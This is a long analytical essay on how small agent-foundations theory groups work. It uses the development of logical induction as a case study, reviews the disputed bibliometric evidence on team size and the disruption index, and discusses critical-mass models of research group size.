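# What makes small foundational theory groups productive, and what this implies for agent foundations

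## What a foundational theory group produces

Agent foundations is research that seeks precise definitions and theorems about agency, goals, beliefs and decision-making, to help understand powerful AI systems and align them, which means making them act as the people responsible for them intend. A handful of small foundational theory groups do most of this work. The people in such a group work together for years and mainly produce concepts, definitions and theorems, in an area where nobody has yet settled which definitions are right. Whoever starts or funds a group like this has to choose its size, leader and recruits and decide how to judge it, and all of those choices depend on what the group is supposed to produce.

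In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough that someone could measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or find that it has none. He uses a delivery drone to explain why both matter. The drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and even with a friendly goal it is dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Shallow Review's *Theory* page, part of a survey of technical AI safety research, also lists optimization strength, abstractions and concepts as needing definitions.

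### A worked case: logical induction

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this. If the claim is true, "1+1=2" logically implies it, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950. How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet settled?

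For decades nobody could say what an answer would look like. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this a major obstacle: "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution." The paper collects seventeen properties that the literature wanted from a method. For example, the method should be computable, have beliefs that are consistent in the limit, and avoid extreme confidence without proof. It should also assign about 10% probability to "the nth digit of π is a 7" when the digit is too hard to compute. Some of the properties conflict, so part of the job was to decide which to give up. For instance, no computable method can be consistent in the limit and also guarantee that it will approach full belief in a true general law as it sees all the instances.

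Scott Garrabrant, the first author, later wrote in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that the search began around June 2013. By December he had a proposal, which he took to Abram Demski, an acquaintance from a local meet-up who turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem. They worked on it together, found that it responded badly to some observations, and dropped it. Garrabrant then set a smaller target, the Benford test, which an algorithm passes if it learns the right frequency for sentences whose truth looks random to any sufficiently fast program. For example, it should assign a probability of about 30% to the first digit of an extremely large Ackermann number being 1. After about six months of failures, he had an algorithm that passed, but it was "really hacky and ugly" and did not obviously settle on a probability for any single sentence.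 Demski had a method that did settle, and Garrabrant spent most of the next year trying to get both properties in one algorithm.

In February 2016, walking to work, he noticed that both were special cases of one condition: no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees the probabilities each day and bets when he likes can win an infinite amount. The same day, he and Jessica Taylor, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, showed that some probabilities meet a version of this condition.

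The published definition has four parts.

- A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, …, one per day. Each list gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, and a share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true.
- A deductive process is a slow stream of theorems. Dₙ is the finite set proved by day n.
- A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, …, which buy and sell shares depending on the prices so far.
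- To test a trader, value its accumulated holdings T₁ + … + Tₙ on every day n, under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if all these values together have a floor but no ceiling.

A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation, can exploit it. Suppose shares in "1+1=2" always cost 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. Once the proof appears, each purchase brings a sure gain of 50 cents. The trader's winnings grow without limit, while it never risks more than it spent before the proof, so this market is not a logical inductor.

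Taylor's contribution was to require that strategies vary continuously with prices. Without that requirement, a trader could profit at every price from a sentence equivalent to "my price is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents and selling at or above it. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price, and the market can settle there.

Many results follow from this one condition. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the short version of the paper, explains that if a fast program can spot a pattern in logic that the prices ignore, a trader can profit from the gap. Suppose a fast program can write down a sequence of theorems, however long their proofs, and consider the price of the nth theorem on day n. If infinitely many of these prices were below, say, 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a theorem, wait for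 its proof and make at least five cents. So in a logical inductor these prices must tend to one dollar, often long before the proofs exist. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to satisfy two of the seventeen wishes, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others followed. They take this as evidence for the definition. It is the right sort of evidence, because nobody can prove a definition correct, but we can see whether it yields properties that nobody built in. They also say that the algorithm wastes resources and cannot choose what to reason about, and they call the whole account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

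The search for the condition took about 32 months, and the core of the existence proof took less than a day. That comparison is a little exaggerated, because it relies on one participant's memory of a success and because the failed algorithms had supplied the test cases that the definition later unified. Even so, cleaning up the theory took another six months, and by Garrabrant's account the algorithm hardly needed improving.

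### Solving, building and defining

Timothy Gowers divided mathematicians into problem solvers and theory builders. For agent foundations, it helps to treat the search for definitions as a third activity.

Levine's survey contains a good example of a stated problem. FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, and Levine reports that researchers have now checked such cooperation by machine. A version that searches only proofs up to length k also cooperates with its copy once k is large enough. The problem is to find how large k must be. Finding that bound solves it, and a proof checker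 can confirm the answer.

Building a theory on accepted definitions is more open-ended. Once logical inductors were defined, people could ask whether they are well calibrated, whether they trust their own future beliefs, and what happens when one adds an axiom. The answers are theorems, but someone still has to judge which theorems are worth proving.

Finding the definitions has no such clear endpoint. *Our research agenda*, from Dovetail, an agent foundations group led by Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood, says that its problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria". The task is to find definitions that other people come to accept as capturing what matters about AI systems, and no proof checker can certify that. In practice, researchers move between finding definitions and solving stated problems. Garrabrant reached his definition through a stated problem, the Benford test, which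 he had made up for the purpose.

### Not really mathematics, not really science

This mixture makes the work hard to explain. Agent foundations researchers want to understand real agents with methods that are almost entirely mathematical, and they do not yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that this fits neither the familiar model of a scientist, who looks for a theory that explains an observed phenomenon, nor that of a mathematician, who derives theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real.

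This is why Altair finds it awkward when people ask what experiments he plans. The agents that concern him do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build just to test them, and he thinks current models do not show the phenomenon he wants to study. He also does not think he lacks data, since the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms are already known. He thinks researchers still need to understand what these imply. His favourite comparison is computability theory, which people worked out largely without experiments and partly before computers existed.

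The main objection, from a commenter outside the field, was that without experiments a group can't find out whether its mathematical framework corresponds to anything, and may go on proving correct theorems about the wrong objects indefinitely. The commenter argued that the famous cases of pure thought that later proved useful are a selected sample, because nobody tells stories about elegant mathematics that stayed useless, and that computation may be a rare example of a concept that formalises well. The commenter added that humans and today's AI models are available as test subjects, and that if a theory of agency explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it for the first really dangerous system.

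Another commenter cited relativity, information theory and Turing machines in reply, and added that most experiments also come to nothing, so theory's low success rate proves little unless one also counts the value of its successes. The critic replied that those theories survived because people later tested them hard. Altair conceded more than his essay had suggested. He said that by "experiments" he had meant things like running machine-learning code. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years.

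The critic is right that a check is missing. Logical induction's theorems are sound and its definition has a dozen properties researchers had long wanted, but none of that establishes that any real AI system reasons in a similar way. The objection shows that outsiders will have trouble telling good work from bad for years, which is a weaker conclusion than that the work is bad. Two commenters also corrected Altair's comparison with Turing, pointing out that Turing's 1936 paper attacked a purely mathematical question posed by David Hilbert and that practical computing came later. Turing's definition of computation came out of a stated problem, much as Garrabrant's definition did.

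### What "productive" can mean

One could measure a group's output by counting its papers or theorems, or by asking whether other people use its concepts, whether it has shown that some approaches don't work, or whether anyone has used its results in real AI systems. Logical induction scores very differently on these measures.

In January 2016, two and a half years in, Garrabrant had one abandoned proposal, a couple of algorithms for a test he had devised, and papers in preparation. A month later he had the definition, and many theorems followed because a good definition makes them easy to prove. Ten years later, Levine still presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, though Garrabrant and his coauthors said it had no practical use.

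Dead ends are the easiest product to overlook. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts on the Benford test, describes an approach that fails the test because the failure is "surprising and insightful". Impossibility proofs also record dead ends, and do so more permanently. In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved that some of the seventeen wishes cannot all be satisfied together.

Groups also differ in which of these they aim to produce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group in a neighbouring area, wants to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings and then use the explanations to train safer models. Its director, Paul Christiano, gives it roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He adds in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve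 months. Altair can't give a similar timeframe. A funder who held both groups to the same standard, whether papers per year or use in real systems, would misjudge at least one of them.

### The author team, the standing group and the field

People who say that small is better in research may mean the author team, the standing group or the field. An author team is the people who sign one paper. A standing group is the people who work together for years in one place or under one leader, whether or not they sign the same papers. The field is everyone who works on the subject and might use the results.

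The number of names on *Logical Induction* is not the size of the group behind the idea. The paper has five authors. They do not include Demski, who had discussed the problem with Garrabrant since 2013, or Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, who proved one of the intermediate results. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) has seven authors, including Demski, with affiliations at MIRI and three Californian universities. Garrabrant joined MIRI's full-time staff only in December 2015, two months before the discovery.

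Most studies of team size count authors, because they are easy to count. A director can't work out how many people to hire from a finding that small author teams do more original work, because a theorist can write alone in a department of sixty. The size of the field is also separate from the size of a group. Altair would like as many agent foundations researchers as there were nuclear physicists or cosmologists, and he would be satisfied with hundreds of groups the size of his own.

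### Groups active in 2026

The standing groups in agent foundations and the theory next to it are mostly very small.

- Dovetail works remotely. For its summer fellowship Dovetail (2026) planned a group of roughly four to six people under Altair and Harwood, paid for by the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. An earlier list, Dovetail's *Contributors*, had five names including the two leaders.
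- ARC lists five full-time researchers, Christiano among them, and one person in operations. Christiano expects it to grow rapidly.
- The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) is Vanessa Kosoy's group, which is building a mathematical theory of learning agents. Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding appeal, named a team of two, herself and Alex Appel, looking for a third, with spending of about $400,000 over the previous year. ALTER (2026), the Israeli nonprofit that helps to administer the group, reports that Kosoy and her research team have funding until about the end of 2027.
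- Simplex, founded by the physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai, studies how networks represent information internally. Simplex calls itself "a small team" and gives no number. Its funder, in Astera's *AI Safety*, describes it as Astera's largest effort in that area.

*Sequent*, the founding announcement of a new organisation since renamed Resolution, set out plans for a larger group, with a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

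## Do small teams do more original work?

Most of the statistical case for small teams comes from one paper, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). Wu, Wang and Evans compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and concluded that small teams more often open new directions, while large teams more often develop existing ones. Critics have since disputed the result, its defenders have published two replies, and in October 2026 two Princeton researchers reported the opposite. "Team" means the author team throughout this dispute, so even a settled answer would show only whether theorists should write alone, in pairs or in larger groups.

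### The 2019 finding

Nobody can read 65 million works and judge how original they are, so Wu and colleagues looked at how later work cites them. They used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had proposed in 2017 for patents. If later researchers cite a paper and ignore the works it built on, the paper has taken their place. If they cite it together with those works, it has developed them. For a paper F,

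DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

- N_F is the number of later papers that cite F but none of F's references.
- N_B is the number that cite both F and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not F.

The index runs from −1 to +1. Suppose 40 papers cite F but none of its references, 20 cite F and at least one of its references, and 140 cite only its references. Then DI = (40 − 20)/200 = 0.10, which makes F mildly disruptive.

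Two well-known physics papers show how widely scores can vary. A 1987 paper by Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced a model of self-organised criticality, in which a system drifts to a tipping point without being tuned. Most later papers that cite it do not cite its predecessors, and it scores 0.86. A 1995 paper reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s, in a gas of sodium atoms. Researchers nearly always cite it with earlier work, and it scores −0.58. The work earned Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize, so a negative score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

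Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. The decline held in about 90% of disciplines. Of single-author papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. However, ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work.

People who write alone may differ from people who join big projects, and that could explain the decline. But the decline also appears among papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, in records of about 38 million scholars. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that nearly two thirds of the decline remains after this comparison and adjustments for subject matter. The comparison removes lasting differences between people,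 but not the reasons someone takes on one project alone and another with nine colleagues. Those reasons may have a lot to do with how original the project is.

The paper advised funders to support a range of team sizes and investigate what small teams contribute. James Evans, its senior author, went further in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*. He said that funders should behave like venture capitalists and "fund a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", expecting most to fail.

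However, Wu and colleagues also found that when small teams acknowledged funding from large government agencies, their papers were no more disruptive than those of large teams. They suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that teams may feel bound to the plans they submitted. The data don't show which explanation is right. But if either of the last two is, a funder who picks a small theory group and then holds it to a detailed proposal may lose any advantage of its small size.

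### Longer reference lists lower the score

Now suppose that F had cited more works but was otherwise the same. Five of the 40 papers that cited F alone also cite one of the added works, so they move from N_F to N_B. Another 200 papers cite the added works but not F. The counts become 35, 25 and 340, and DI = 10/400 = 0.025. F's contribution is unchanged and the same 60 papers cite it, but its score has fallen by three quarters.

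This matters because large teams tend to cite more. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that longer reference lists also distort comparisons over time. Scientists publish more papers each year, with longer reference lists, so the total number of citations grows by about 5% annually. The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so pooling sixty years of papers can make the growth of reference lists look like an effect of team size.

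They compared two kinds of article in the journal *PNAS*, which in 2011 began to publish some articles in a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. The two kinds had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the long articles had 39% more references. The long articles also had disruption scores closer to zero, and in their statistical model the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

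Petersen and colleagues then analysed about 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the number of references and citations. With these controls, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between 2 and 25 authors was 0.09 standard deviations, which they call noise.

They also objected to the 2019 paper's use of percentiles. Most papers score so close to zero that a trivial change in the index can move a paper past millions of others. For example, in Wu and colleagues' own figures, review articles averaged −0.0009, at the 46th percentile, and the articles they reviewed averaged 0.0008, at the 77th. A gap of less than 0.002, on a scale two units long, covered 31 percentiles. The 2019 paper's most striking number, a fall of 70 percentiles between one author and fifty, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

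### Small teams wait longer for recognition

Petersen and colleagues counted only the citations that a paper and its references received in the first five years. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this window is too short. (Lingfei Wu was also first author of the 2019 paper.) They reproduced the positive result with a five-year window, then fitted the same model to papers from other years, counting citations up to 2020. The slope turned negative once the window reached ten years.

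Papers from 1995 and 2015 differ in many ways besides the time they have had to collect citations, so this comparison alone does not settle the matter. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a better test, scoring the same 676,831 papers from 2005 twice. Larger teams looked more disruptive with a five-year window but less disruptive with a twenty-year window.

Their explanation is that researchers take longer to notice work by small teams. The 2019 paper had measured this with a "Sleeping Beauty" index, which is high when a paper attracts little attention for years and then a burst of it. On average, papers with one or two authors ranked twice as high on this index as papers with ten. Until researchers notice such a paper, they go on citing its references, so N_R grows and the score stays near zero. The same delay would probably count against theorists who write alone or in pairs if they were assessed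 on five years of citations.

### How large is the effect?

By 2025 two groups had reached opposite conclusions using different databases, citation windows and controls. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tried to find out which of these choices mattered. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of reasonable choices and examine the spread of results. Leibel and Bornmann ran 320 models on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 with complete reference data, varying the definition of the index, the citation window, the controls, the treatment of extreme cases, and whether to compare authors with themselves.

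Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 of them and significantly more disruptive in 38, and the other 60 showed no clear effect. Even on the same data, each side's preferred model supported that side's conclusion. The 2019 method estimated that disruption fell by 0.024 standard deviations per added author, while the method of Petersen and colleagues estimated that it rose by 0.006.

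Leibel and Bornmann then kept only the models they considered defensible. These had to compare each author's papers with one another, because creative people may prefer small teams, and control for citation counts, because of citation inflation. They also excluded models with five-year windows, since disruption scores can take more than ten years to settle. Of the 60 remaining models, 58 showed a significant negative effect and none showed a significant positive one.

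So the 2019 paper was right about the direction on the standard index, but the average effect was only −0.0091 standard deviations per added author. Going from 2 authors to 7, which covers about three quarters of the papers, lowers disruption by about 5% of a standard deviation, or about 8% in the most extreme model. The gap between a median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30%. That probably overstates the differences between people, since most authors had only a few papers in the sample and luck widens the gap. Even so, Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute "about equally" to disruptive research.

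They left open whether to control for the number of references. Half of the 60 models do and half do not, because someone with a really new idea may have little to cite. Their example is Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output, which launched a new line of research and cited only six works. If short lists can result from originality, controlling for reference counts removes part of the originality the index should detect, but not controlling for them keeps the mechanical distortion. No regression can decide between the two, so someone would have to look at why particular papers have short lists.

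### A new index with the opposite result

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the distortion accounts for most of the old finding. They analysed 47 million papers from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. The average disruption score fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 entries, then levelled off near zero, with much the same curve for every team size. About 85% of the fall remained when they shuffled the citations between papers, which removed any information about which papers were disruptive.

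To compare teams of all sizes on an equal footing, they then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the distribution of reference-list lengths matched that of single-author papers. When they recalculated the scores, disruption rose with team size for every citation window from two to thirty years, and also with no limit on the window. This directly challenges Lin and colleagues' reply, because lengthening the window no longer makes disruption fall with team size.

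But Huang and Xie point out that deleting references raises a paper's score, and that the papers of large teams lose the most references. Ten references picked at random from a list of forty are also not the ten that the researchers would have kept. If the deletion removes the famous predecessor that everyone cites along with the paper, the paper will look disruptive. The procedure may therefore overcorrect. Leibel and Bornmann's models give some reason to suspect this, since none of the thirty that control for reference counts, out of a final sixty, has a significantly positive result. Huang and Xie call the balancing a diagnostic and say that it does not identify a causal effect.

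Their second step was to build a new measure, the one-reference disruption index or 1D. It scores the paper against each reference r separately, and averages the results:

1D = average of DI(F, r) over all references r

Here DI(F, r) is the standard index calculated as if r were the only work that F cites. Because each score uses only one reference, a longer reference list no longer automatically lowers the result.

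Average 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the rise appeared in all four broad scientific domains and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The size of the rise is unclear. The standard deviation of 1D across papers is about 0.15, so these averages imply a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations, far larger than anything found with the old index. But a caption in the supplement gives the rise as 0.019, or about an eighth of a standard deviation.

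### Do prizes show which index is right?

To validate 1D, Huang and Xie tested both indices on six collections of celebrated papers. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen celebrated paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Collection | Papers used | Standard index | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
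| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The standard index does badly on this test, and in two of the collections it ranks celebrated papers below ordinary ones more often than not. But the test assumes that prizes go to disruptive work. The work on the sodium condensate won a Nobel Prize for confirming and extending what others had begun. A low score is correct for that work, but this table counts it as a failure.

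Large teams may also win more prizes for reasons unrelated to disruption, such as access to expensive equipment or a higher profile. The Nobel papers in the sample had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for papers from the same domain and decade. If so, a measure that rises with team size will do well when tested on prizes, and the test can't serve as independent evidence that large teams are disruptive. Huang and Xie found that reference counts alone could not reproduce their results, but they report no such check for team size or citation counts. They acknowledge that recognition can reflect influence, importance or the habits of awarding bodies.

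Both sides cite Nobel papers. In the 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues reported that Nobel papers ranked on average among the most disruptive 2%, and that disruptive papers by small teams were nearly three times as common among Nobel papers as in a control group. This finding and Huang and Xie's average of 6.45 authors can both be true, since many of the papers could still have only one or two authors.

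### The reply to Huang and Xie

A reply, also from Lingfei Wu's group, came within the month. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) re-examined the sodium condensate paper, which scores −0.55 on the old index with the newer data and +0.61 on 1D. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against its most important predecessor, the discovery of a condensate in rubidium a few months earlier, but close to +1 against two much less cited papers on ways of trapping atoms. 1D gives every reference equal weight, so those two count as much as the rubidium paper.

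They show that this will happen often. The score against a single reference can be negative only if more than half of the papers that cite F also cite that reference, so it can't be negative for a reference with fewer than half as many citations as F. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones raise the average.

Suppose that F has one reference, a famous paper, with the same counts as before (40, 20 and 140). Both indices give 0.10. Now suppose that F also cites an obscure paper. Five of the 60 papers that cite F also cite the obscure one, and all five cite the famous one too. Five further papers cite only the obscure one. F's score against the obscure paper is (55 − 5)/65, or about 0.77, so 1D rises to 0.43, while the old index falls only from 0.100 to 0.098. A longer reference list can therefore make a paper look less disruptive than it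 is under the old index, but far more disruptive under 1D.

The same arithmetic may also explain 1D's success with prizes. Celebrated papers usually have many more citations than most of the works they cite, and this alone pushes their score towards +1. In a sample of 511 Nobel papers, Lin and colleagues found 107 with a negative score on the old index, and 106 of those have a positive score on 1D. They also showed that dropping the minus signs from the old index raises its AUC for Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. Much of 1D's advantage could therefore come from separating important papers from ordinary ones, rather than from telling the two kinds of important paper apart.

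Huang and Xie's paper contains a possible remedy, a version of 1D that gives more weight to highly cited references. But all their reported results use the unweighted version, and the reply examines only that version. An obvious check is whether large teams still do better on the weighted version.

To examine team size itself, Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40) in a set of 9.4 million journal articles. Papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to fall among the 5% with the lowest disruption scores, especially when they had ten or more authors. This is a cleaner comparison than deleting references, because the reference lists are real, but it supports a narrower claim than the one from 2019. The reply gives no matching figure for the top 5%, and a higher share of strongly developmental papers does not imply a lower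 share of strongly disruptive ones.

The two groups even disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer. Huang and Xie find that it falls sharply as lists grow to 30 references, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend once they hold team size constant. Both groups used OpenAlex, so a third party could settle this fairly quickly.

Researchers also disagree about whether the index works at all. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes an exchange in *Nature* that summer about a separate claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that papers with no recorded references largely explain that decline. Such papers get the maximum score of 1 by definition, even if their references are only missing from the database. The researchers who made the original claim disputed the criticism, and Curry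 and Waltman judge the debate unsettled. The problem could also affect findings about team size, because single-author papers tend to have short reference lists. Huang and Xie excluded papers with fewer than five references for this reason, and Leibel and Bornmann excluded those with fewer than ten.

On balance, small author teams have a small advantage on the old index when researchers use long windows and compare papers by the same author. Large teams have an advantage on the new index, but scores on that index rise with the length of the reference list for reasons that have little to do with originality. Neither result is strong enough to justify a rule about how many authors a paper should have.

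### How much of this applies to theory

None of these samples isolates foundational mathematics. Leibel and Bornmann's sample consists mostly of papers from biology (49%) and medicine (32%), and has no category for mathematics. Huang and Xie divide science into health, life, physical and social sciences. Wu and colleagues present nine fields, none of which is mathematics.

The closest thing to a test on theory is a small check in the 2019 paper. Wu and colleagues split 4,258 papers posted to a preprint archive between 1992 and 2003 by whether they contained figures, assuming that theoretical papers have fewer. Disruption fell with team size both among the 1,502 papers without figures and among the rest. This mildly supports applying the finding to theorists, but a lack of figures is a crude sign of theory, and the check has the same weakness over reference lists as the main result.

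Computer science, a close neighbour of agent foundations, was one of two fields where the 2019 pattern consistently failed to hold. Wu and colleagues attributed this, perhaps correctly, to their database, which covered journals but not the conference proceedings where computer scientists publish much of their work. Such a database would also miss some of the important steps in agent foundations, which first appeared as forum posts.

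The index also works poorly for research that searches for definitions. *Logical Induction* answered a question that had been open for decades, and anyone writing about it has good reason to cite the earlier attempts too. Each paper that cites both would count towards N_B and make the result look like a refinement of old work, although the new definition was the original part. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that "theory" and "model" are more common in the titles of developmental papers, and "tool", "device" and "technique" in those of disruptive ones. A theoretical paper's low disruption score may reflect how people cite theory more than how original the paper is.

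Most of these analyses also leave out papers that have never been cited. Huang and Xie found that these make up 39% of single-author papers in OpenAlex but only 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Some of the uncited items will be editorials and other short pieces. Still, any advantage for small teams applies only to papers that get cited, and a theorist who works alone runs a greater risk of not being cited.

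Differences in prestige within a team may matter as much as its size. *The golden cage of science* (2026) compares papers by the gap in prestige between the first and last authors. In both small and large teams, disruption was highest when the two had similar standing and fell as the gap widened. Large teams with evenly matched first and last authors could be as disruptive as small teams, and pairs could lose their advantage when one author far outranked the other. This result is a correlation, and it does not transfer easily to mathematics, where papers usually list authors alphabetically. It does suggest that a small group of junior theorists around one well-known leader might lack the independence that people hope to get from a small team.

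All of these studies count authors, so they provide no evidence about whether a standing group has reached critical mass, the size below which it is vulnerable.

These results suggest that group leaders should leave authorship to the people doing the work. Limiting papers to two or three names would gain little even if the 2019 finding is right, and it could discourage the conversations that theorists need. In Leibel and Bornmann's sample, the gap between a median author and one in the top tenth was about six times the gap between teams of two and seven. Even if luck accounts for half of the gap between authors, whom a group hires matters more than how many people sign each paper.

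## How many colleagues a theorist needs

Counts of authors, such as those by Wu and colleagues, don't show how many colleagues a theorist needs. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, studied standing research groups and estimated a critical mass for two dozen subjects. Economists have also measured what happened to mathematicians who stayed behind when political upheavals in Germany and the Soviet Union separated them from many of their colleagues. The two kinds of evidence conflict on how much colleagues matter.

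### Counting pairs

In Kenna and Berche's model, each member of a group has an individual strength, a on average, which covers talent but also teaching load, prestige and collaborators elsewhere. Each pair of members who work together adds a further amount, b on average. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its total strength is

S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2 = (a − b/2)N + (b/2)N²

Dividing a group's strength by its size, N, gives its strength per head, or quality. Quality rises in a straight line as the group grows, because each newcomer brings a link to every existing member. But nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues, so the model assumes that at a certain size, the breakpoint, the group divides into subgroups with weaker ties between them. Beyond the breakpoint, an extra colleague adds much less to quality.

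Suppose a funder can pay for 12 theorists and has to decide whether to put them all in one group. The table uses a = 1 and two values of b, all three chosen for illustration.

| Arrangement | Working pairs | Total strength, b = 0.1 | Total strength, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 12 | 66 | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| Two groups of 6 | 30 | 15.0 | 12.3 |
| Four groups of 3 | 12 | 13.2 | 12.1 |

With b = 0.1, the single group is 24% stronger than two groups of six, but with b = 0.01, it is only 3% stronger. The model leaves out the main advantage of separate groups, which is that they may try different definitions. If b is small, even a modest benefit from that would outweigh the pairs lost by splitting.

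### Fits to British research scores

In the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, expert panels graded the work each university submitted in each subject. Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a quality score out of 100, using the weights from the English funding formula. World-leading work counted in full, internationally excellent work counted three sevenths, and internationally recognised work one seventh. They plotted quality against the number of researchers and fitted two straight lines that meet at the breakpoint.

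The 45 applied mathematics groups ranged from one person to about 80. Quality rose steeply with group size up to a breakpoint of 12.5 people, and slowly after that. Kenna and Berche found no breakpoint in the data for the 37 pure mathematics groups. The smallest of these had four members, so they concluded that the breakpoint must be four or less. *Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) later extended the analysis to statistics, a field that had been harder to fit.

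| Subject | Critical mass | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | at most 2 | at most 4 |
| Economics and econometrics | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 11 ± 3 |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 12.5 ± 1.8 |
| Statistics and operational research | 9 ± 3 | 17 ± 6 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 19 ± 3 |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25 ± 5 |

Critical mass is always half the breakpoint. If quality is flat above the breakpoint, an extra person in a group larger than that adds only the average. An extra person in a smaller group adds their own strength and a link to everyone already there, so the addition grows with the group and overtakes the large group's average at exactly half the breakpoint. Critical mass is therefore the size above which a national funder gains more by adding a researcher to a group still below the breakpoint than to one beyond it.

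Kenna and Berche also describe groups below this size as vulnerable to extinction, but they used scores from a single year and did not follow any groups to see which survived. In a later review, *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015), they say there is no threshold below which good research is impossible.

The fitted lines suggest that splitting a small group lowers quality much more in applied mathematics than in pure mathematics. Below the breakpoint, quality in applied mathematics was roughly 5 + 2.5N for a group of N people. A group of 12 would score 35 and a group of 6 would score 20, so splitting the larger group in half would lower quality by over 40%. That figure is rough, because the intercept of 5 has a margin of error of 4. For large applied groups the line was 32 + 0.4N, and Kenna and Berche report that the line for pure mathematics looks similar.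 On a line like that, the same split would lower quality by about 7%.

Nobody has measured b for agent foundations, so it isn't clear which of these fields it resembles. It uses the methods of pure mathematics, but no proof can show that a definition is the right one, so a person looking for definitions needs someone to argue with. Logical induction depended on Garrabrant's exchanges with Demski and Taylor. That suggests each working pair adds a lot, perhaps as much as in applied mathematics or philosophy. But the discovery needed only a few such pairs, and Garrabrant did most of the searching before he joined MIRI's staff.

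ARC, Dovetail and CORAL all have at least the critical mass for pure mathematics but less than that for applied mathematics, so whether they are too small depends on which field they are compared with.

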